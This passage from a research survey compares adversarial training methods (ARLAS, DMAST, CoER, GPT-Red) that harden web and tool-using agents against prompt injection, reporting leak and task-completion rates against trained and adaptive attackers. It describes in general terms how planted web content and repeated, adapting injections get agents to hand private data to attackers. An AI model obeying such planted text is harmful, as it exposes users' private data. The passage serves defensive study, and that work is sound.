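|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 5% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% | 40% | 75% | 60% | 40% |

During training, each attacker meets only the agent with the same number. Both runs show a leak rate of 40% at every stage, so their training curves look identical. The runs differ in the other cells, which pair attackers with agents from other stages. In the cycling run, agent 3 is as vulnerable to attacker 1 as agent 1 was. In the other run, each new agent leaks less than the last against any given attacker, and each new attacker causes more leaks than the last in any given agent.

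Wang and colleagues tested every attacker against every agent from five stages of ARLAS training: untrained, after imitation, and at rounds 5, 10 and 15. Against a fixed attacker, later agents leaked less and completed more tasks. Against a fixed agent, later attackers caused more leaks. When both sides came from the same stage, attack success rose while safe completion stayed fairly stable. The agent's average reward depends only on safe completion, so it would have looked nearly flat while both sides improved.

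In the DMAST grid, the agent's safe completion rate against the untrained attacker rose from 19.6% to 31.2% by round 10, and its leak rate fell from 7.1% to 4.9%. The attacker from round 5 succeeded about three times as often as the untrained one. By round 10, the attacker had specialised in getting past trained agents and was not correspondingly better against the untrained agent. The newest attacker is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous for every agent, which is a reason to test against several attackers.

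Wallace and colleagues found less specialisation in a smaller experiment with GPT-Red's training method. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all saved versions of the agent. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well against the agent it had practised on but worse against others.

CoER's pools provide a rough version of this test during training, since they repeatedly match current and past attackers and agents against each other. In the first third of the run, the current attacker did 1.8 percentage points worse than past attackers against the current agent. In the last third, it did 7.6 points better. The current agent resisted the current attacker better than past agents did, by 5.5 points in the first third and 4.3 points in the last. By the end, both therefore outperformed their earlier versions, although changes in the mix of tasks may explain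 part of these differences.

A grid of saved versions can still overstate robustness, because all its attackers come from the same training run. An agent may resist all of them and still fail against an attacker trained separately. Czempin and Gleave tested for this by freezing a trained agent and training new attackers against it. Their agents were small networks that played simple two-player games. In Laser Tag, where players try to hit each other with light beams, an agent trained only against itself lost to new attackers that had trained for less than 60% as long.

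They then trained agents against groups of opponents that learned at the same time, each from a different random starting point. With 80 opponents, a new attacker needed almost twice as much training to win, but attackers that kept training eventually beat these agents too. The defence took a lot of computation because every opponent trained for as long as the agent did. In Simple Push, where one player tries to work out which of two landmarks the other is protecting, two opponents gave as much protection as 16.

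Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents an agent needs to train against depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on the size of the game's environment. If they are right, training a web agent against 80 copies of an attacker that always uses a fake support form would protect it less than training it against a few attackers that use different tricks.

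## What the trained agents achieved

All four systems produced agents that resist attacks better than the models they started from. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the attacker used in the test. Only part of the improvement comes from the terminal reward, because ARLAS, DMAST and CoER also trained their agents to imitate stronger models.

### ARLAS with and without an attacker

Wang and colleagues tested their agents on AgentDojo, which they did not use in training, and on held-out BrowserGym tasks. The table compares four Gemma 3 12B agents. The second was trained by reinforcement learning to complete tasks, with no attacker. The third was trained against an attacker with frozen weights, although another model suggested revisions when its attacks failed. "Final attacker" means the one that ARLAS produced.

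| Agent | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDojo, task success | BrowserGym, leaks with no attack | BrowserGym, leaks against final attacker | BrowserGym, safe completion against final attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.3% | 24.4% | 2% | 55% | 15% |
| Tasks only | 8.0% | 21.4% | 6% | 48% | 26% |
| Frozen attacker | 6.5% | 25.7% | 3% | 39% | 34% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% | 3% | 34% | 35% |

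The gain on AgentDojo is small, especially for Qwen3 14B, where attack success fell from 1.6% to 1.4% and task success rose from 30.2% to 31.2%. The standard errors on attack success are about 0.1 points over three random seeds, but they don't include the uncertainty from testing on a limited set of cases. If the test used all 949 of AgentDojo's attack pairings, ARLAS stopped eight or nine more attacks on Gemma and about two more on Qwen. Qwen resisted these fixed attacks so well before training that the benchmark could hardly have shown a large improvement.

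Against the final attacker on BrowserGym, the ARLAS agent leaked far less than the untrained agent and safely completed more than twice as many tasks, with standard errors of at most two percentage points. The average leak rate across four attackers and a no-attack condition fell from 19% to 12%.

The agent trained on tasks alone became more capable without becoming safer. With no attacker present, it completed 59% of BrowserGym tasks, compared with 38% for the untrained model and 56% for ARLAS. But its average leak rate was the same as the untrained model's, and on AgentDojo it was easier to attack. It also put private details into a tool call in 6% of the BrowserGym episodes that contained no attack. It may have learned to fill in any field it found, since nothing in its training penalized that.

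An agent trained against a frozen attacker leaked in 39% of episodes against the final ARLAS attacker, so 16 of the 21 points by which ARLAS reduced leaks did not require an attacker that learns. The other five points are less certain because each agent's leak rate has a standard error of two points. The choice of test attacker could also favour either agent, since the ARLAS agent had trained against earlier versions of that attacker, but the attacker had also trained against the ARLAS agent.

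### What reinforcement learning added in DMAST

Liu and colleagues report results after each stage of training, so readers can separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the earlier imitation. They tested the agent on the 28 held-out MiniWob++ exercises and on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark it had never trained on. The attacker was Gemma 3 27B, which did not learn during the test. The figures are percentages. Standard errors are 1.0 to 1.5 points on MiniWob++. On VisualWebArena, they are 4 to 5 points for leaks and 2 to 3 points for safe completion.

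| Stage | MiniWob++, leaks | MiniWob++, safe completion | VisualWebArena, leaks | VisualWebArena, safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.9 | 14.0 | 41.2 | 6.2 |
| Imitation | 16.8 | 19.5 | 36.4 | 5.1 |
| Task-focused reasoning | 15.3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.8 | 25.7 | 21.4 | 10.2 |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the reduction in leaks, 4.5 of the 8.1 points on MiniWob++ and 15.3 of the 19.8 on VisualWebArena. The two earlier stages produced most of the gain in completed tasks, 9.3 of the 11.7 points on MiniWob++.

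The VisualWebArena percentages are consistent with about 98 scored episodes per agent. If so, the full training cut leaks from 40 episodes to 21 and raised safe completions from 6 to 10. The drop in leaks is about three times its standard error, but the rise in safe completions is only about one standard error. Liu and colleagues describe task completion on these unfamiliar sites as doubling, but four more completions are too few to support that claim. The MiniWob++ result is much firmer because its standard errors suggest about 900 episodes, but those episodes repeat only 28 exercises, so they are weaker evidence about other web tasks than 900 different exercises would be.

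The task-focused reasoning stage may not have been essential. When Liu and colleagues skipped it and went straight from imitation to reinforcement learning, the agent leaked in 11.2% of MiniWob++ episodes after ten rounds and completed 23.8% safely, both within error of the full method's results. The gap in leaks was wider after five rounds, at 13.4% without the stage and 11.0% with it, so the stage seems mainly to have sped up learning.

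Another comparison used the verifier without the penalties. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned an agent on only those of its own episodes in which it completed the task safely. This agent leaked in 15.1% of MiniWob++ episodes and completed the task in 18.4%. Learning from bad outcomes as well as good ones therefore seems to help, though the DMAST agent also learned from a stronger model's examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that, because one model plays both attacker and agent, learning to write attacks helps it recognise them, so the agent's own reward may not account for all of the drop in leaks.

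### A written instruction as a rival defence

Without training but with strict security instructions, the DMAST agent leaked in 7.4% of MiniWob++ episodes and 8.2% of VisualWebArena episodes. Both rates were lower than the trained agent's, but the untrained agent completed only 15.3% of tasks on MiniWob++ and 3.1% on VisualWebArena.

Giving the trained agent the same instructions worked better than either defence alone. On MiniWob++, it leaked in 4.5% of episodes and completed the task in 25.0%. On VisualWebArena, it leaked in 7.2% and completed the task in 8.2%. With the instructions in place, training mostly increased how many tasks the agent finished. A developer who wanted only to prevent leaks could get most of the benefit from the instructions, with almost no effort.

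This result may overstate how well the instructions work, because the test attacker had no chance to learn how to defeat them. The defences that He and colleagues tested did much worse once attacks could adapt.

### What replaced the leaks

If the agent no longer leaks, an episode can end in a safe completion or a harmless failure. The next table gives the percentage-point change in each during the reinforcement-learning stage alone. The ARLAS row uses the final attacker, and the CoER row counts every successful attack as a leak.

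| System and test | Leaks | Safe completions | Harmless failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARLAS, BrowserGym | −16 | +11 | +5 |
| DMAST, MiniWob++ | −4.5 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| DMAST, VisualWebArena | −15.3 | +2.0 | +13.3 |
| CoER, adaptive attacks | −15.5 | +15.2 | +0.3 |

The DMAST payoffs do not reward the agent for turning a leak into a harmless failure, yet on VisualWebArena that was mostly the effect of training. The agent's leaks there fell by two-fifths, but its average reward would have risen only from −0.84 to −0.80. The agent probably learned to ignore planted forms on simple pages, where doing so let it finish the task, and kept ignoring them on harder sites, where it usually failed anyway.

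CoER's payoffs favour a harmless failure over a leak, but its agent hardly failed more often after training. Training started from a model that could already do most of the tasks, so when the agent resisted an attack, it usually completed the task. The agent's ability seems to have influenced these outcomes more than the penalty for failure did, but the tests differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

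### Verified demonstrations in CoER

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest controlled evaluation of the three academic systems. Each agent faced 157 cases without an attack, 168 with fixed attacks and 1,187 with a trained attacker that adapted during the episode. The figures below are percentages for the adaptive cases, with standard deviations over three evaluation seeds.

| Agent | Attack success | Safe completion |
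|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 41.3 ± 0.9 | 39.6 ± 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | 31.0 ± 0.4 | 46.7 ± 0.6 |
| With an attacker that learns | 28.1 ± 0.3 | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
| With past opponents as well | 25.8 ± 1.0 | 54.8 ± 0.8 |
| After imitating demonstrations | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 76.2 ± 1.1 |

Training against fixed attacks with the same payoffs produced about two-thirds of the drop from 41.3% to 25.8%. The learning attacker had a larger effect on safe completion, adding 6.2 points to the 7.1 gained from fixed attacks. Each agent comes from a single training run, so the smaller improvements could partly reflect chance variation in training.

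The last stage had by far the largest effect. Over the three seeds, 8 of 3,561 adaptive attacks succeeded against the finished agent. To build the demonstrations for this stage, Zhang and colleagues ran attackers saved from the reinforcement-learning stage against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the training tasks. The verifiers kept only safe completions, and further automatic checks removed clumsy episodes, such as those with tool errors. They then chose one demonstration per task and added 853 successful episodes in which no attack had been triggered, for a total of 5,760 demonstrations. The agent learned to reproduce everything the stronger model had written in them.

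Such a demonstration contains far more information than a terminal reward because it gives the agent a complete sequence of actions that worked under attack. The agent can infer from a reward of −1 only that something in its episode went wrong. The quality of a demonstration depends on the model that produced it. GLM-5.2 supplied about four-fifths of the demonstrations, and the test attacker succeeded against that model in only 0.4% of cases. The finished CoER agent is therefore about as resistant to this attacker as its main teacher was.

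### Starting point and training data

Zhang and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment to test whether the reinforcement learning still mattered once the agent had demonstrations. They varied which model received the demonstrations and which attacks the stronger teacher models faced when producing them. All four versions used the same teachers, source tasks, number of demonstrations and number of updates.

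| Starting model | Attacks used to collect demonstrations | Successful attacks out of 1,187 | Safe completions out of 1,187 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed | 178 | 700 |
| Untrained | Trained attackers | 71 | 795 |
| After reinforcement learning | Fixed | 107 | 772 |
| After reinforcement learning | Trained attackers | 3 | 895 |

The first version involved no reinforcement learning, and attacks on it succeeded in 15.0% of cases, compared with roughly 26% for the agent that had only reinforcement learning. Imitating a robust model was thus a better defence than learning from terminal rewards. However, this method requires a robust model to imitate, which a company training the strongest model of its day does not have.

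The remaining versions show that the adversarial training helped in two ways. Replacing the fixed attacks with trained attackers added 95 safe completions for the untrained model. Starting from the agent trained with reinforcement learning added 72 when the demonstrations used fixed attacks. Doing both added 195, or 28 more than the sum of the separate gains. Some of the terminal reward's value was therefore indirect, since it produced the attackers that made the demonstrations more useful. Each version was again trained only once, but a difference of 195 cases is too large to be explained by the choice of evaluation seed.

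Imitation also made the agent worse at some types of task. In a broader test with one fixed attack template and 1,509 pairings of a task and an attack goal, safe completion rose overall from 70.3% to 77.9% after the demonstration stage. But on the travel tasks it fell from 82.1% to 67.1%, although attacks were no more successful than before. Without an attack, the agent completed 11 of the 16 banking tasks, down from 14.

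### Repeated, retrained and unfamiliar attackers

The 0.2% figure comes from a test in which one attacker had one episode per case. A real attacker could try the same task several times, so Zhang and colleagues gave four saved attackers two attempts each and counted a case as compromised if any attempt worked. The number of compromised cases rose from 3 after one attempt to 15 after two, 37 after four and 59 after eight, or 5.0% of the total. The comparable figure for the untrained model after fixed-attack demonstrations was 23.0%. The finished agent had an advantage against these four attackers because they had helped generate its training data.

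The researchers also froze the finished agent and continued training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate began at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% (seven successes), and then fell below its starting rate. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because an attacker that wins fewer than one episode in 150 has almost nothing to learn from and could fail to improve even if the agent had serious weaknesses. A curriculum of easier agents, like the one Yin and colleagues used to overcome this difficulty with GPT-5.6 Luna, would be a much harder test for CoER.

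The most revealing test used the 949 AgentLAB cases. The attacker, GPT-5.4, came from outside the project and could rewrite a failed attack once. CoER had not trained on these kinds of attack goals, although some of the tool environments were familiar.

| Agent | Attack success | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.8% | 70.4% |
| After demonstrations | 14.1% | 77.1% |

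Against GPT-5.4's attacks, reinforcement learning accounted for nearly all of the attacks that training prevented. The demonstrations prevented only 16 more, a difference that could be chance, although they clearly helped the agent finish its tasks. This is the reverse of the result against CoER's own attacker. The demonstrations may have taught the agent to handle the kinds of text that CoER's attackers write, which probably differ from what GPT-5.4 writes.

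The demonstrations carried over well to fixed attacks from another benchmark, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the gap. On the harder version of InjecAgent, attacks succeeded 22.7% of the time against the untrained model, 17.4% after reinforcement learning and 2.0% after the demonstrations. The finished agent's remaining weakness seems to be against unfamiliar attackers that can also adapt.

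### GPT-5.6 and the strongest models

OpenAI mixed attacks written by GPT-Red into the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 did better than earlier OpenAI models on every robustness test they ran. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each domain and all agentic coding tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks on these held-out sets.

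In another test, GPT-Red attacked the model in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with trial runs allowed, and succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. None of the attacks people had written for the competition worked. The largest improvement was on attacks in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, though in this test the attacker wrote to the model directly instead of hiding the message in a tool result.

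It is hard to say how much of this GPT-Red caused, because Wallace and colleagues don't compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks, and the two models in the last comparison differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment on a smaller model, again with direct attacks, provides better evidence. Training against an attacker that learned improved robustness faster and more than training against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could make trial runs. This supports adversarial training in general, but it doesn't measure how much that training contributed to GPT-5.6.

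GPT-Red also wrote many of the test attacks, so the model may be less robust against attackers who use other methods. The competition attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but people wrote them for earlier models and could not revise them against GPT-5.6. The researchers mention measuring whether the model refuses too much, but they give no figures. However, they point out that real attacks would be harder than those in the test with GPT-Red, which omitted the safeguards that surround a deployed model.

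Revising an injection can make it much more likely to succeed. *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), an outside benchmark, tested seven models on 1,024 web tasks, first with an original injection and then with up to 64 attempts that adapted to the agent. The original injections succeeded on between 0.5% and 4.0% of tasks. The adaptive attempts succeeded on 30.7% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.8% and 95.4% against the other five models.

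GPT-5.6 was not tested, but GPT-5.5 is a useful comparison because OpenAI had already trained it on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The original injections succeeded against it 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested, but attacks succeeded on nearly two-thirds of tasks once the attacker could keep trying. The harm would depend on the attacker's goal. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 81.4% of cases when the agent could satisfy the attacker with its answer alone, and in 28.5% when it had to change something in an application. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 40.6% and 7.9%.

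### What the experiments leave open

None of the reported experiments on the four systems changes only the payoff table. The ARLAS agent trained on tasks alone comes closest, but removing the penalty for leaks also meant removing the attacker. Comparing systems doesn't isolate the effect of the payoffs either. CoER penalises harmless failure less than ARLAS does and its reported improvement is larger, but it also uses a different model, a different learning algorithm and longer tasks.

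The three academic systems trained models of 9 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may need this training less. CoER's test attacker compromised GPT-5.4, which had no CoER training, in only 0.8% of cases. But that attacker was trained against small Qwen agents, so it may have been bad at attacking GPT-5.4. The results in *BrowseSafe++* make it unlikely that size alone solves the problem. Small models also limit what the experiments can show about usefulness. Liu and colleagues attribute their agent's 10.2% completion rate on VisualWebArena largely to its limited capacity, and a rate that low gives little indication of how a capable agent would balance safety against completing tasks.

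Another limitation of ARLAS and DMAST is that their tests, like their training, use short episodes and invented secrets, so an agent that never types an email address anywhere can score well in both.

CoER's shopping tasks come closer to testing whether the agent can judge where private data belongs, because it may have to use a one-time passcode that the attacker wants. In the light-bulb case, the fully trained agent used the passcode for the purchase and ignored the planted request for the user's phone number. It safely completed 57.2% of shopping cases under adaptive attack, the lowest rate of the seven domains. The difficulty of the tasks may be enough to explain the low rate, since the untrained model completed only 7 of the 20 shopping tasks without an attack.
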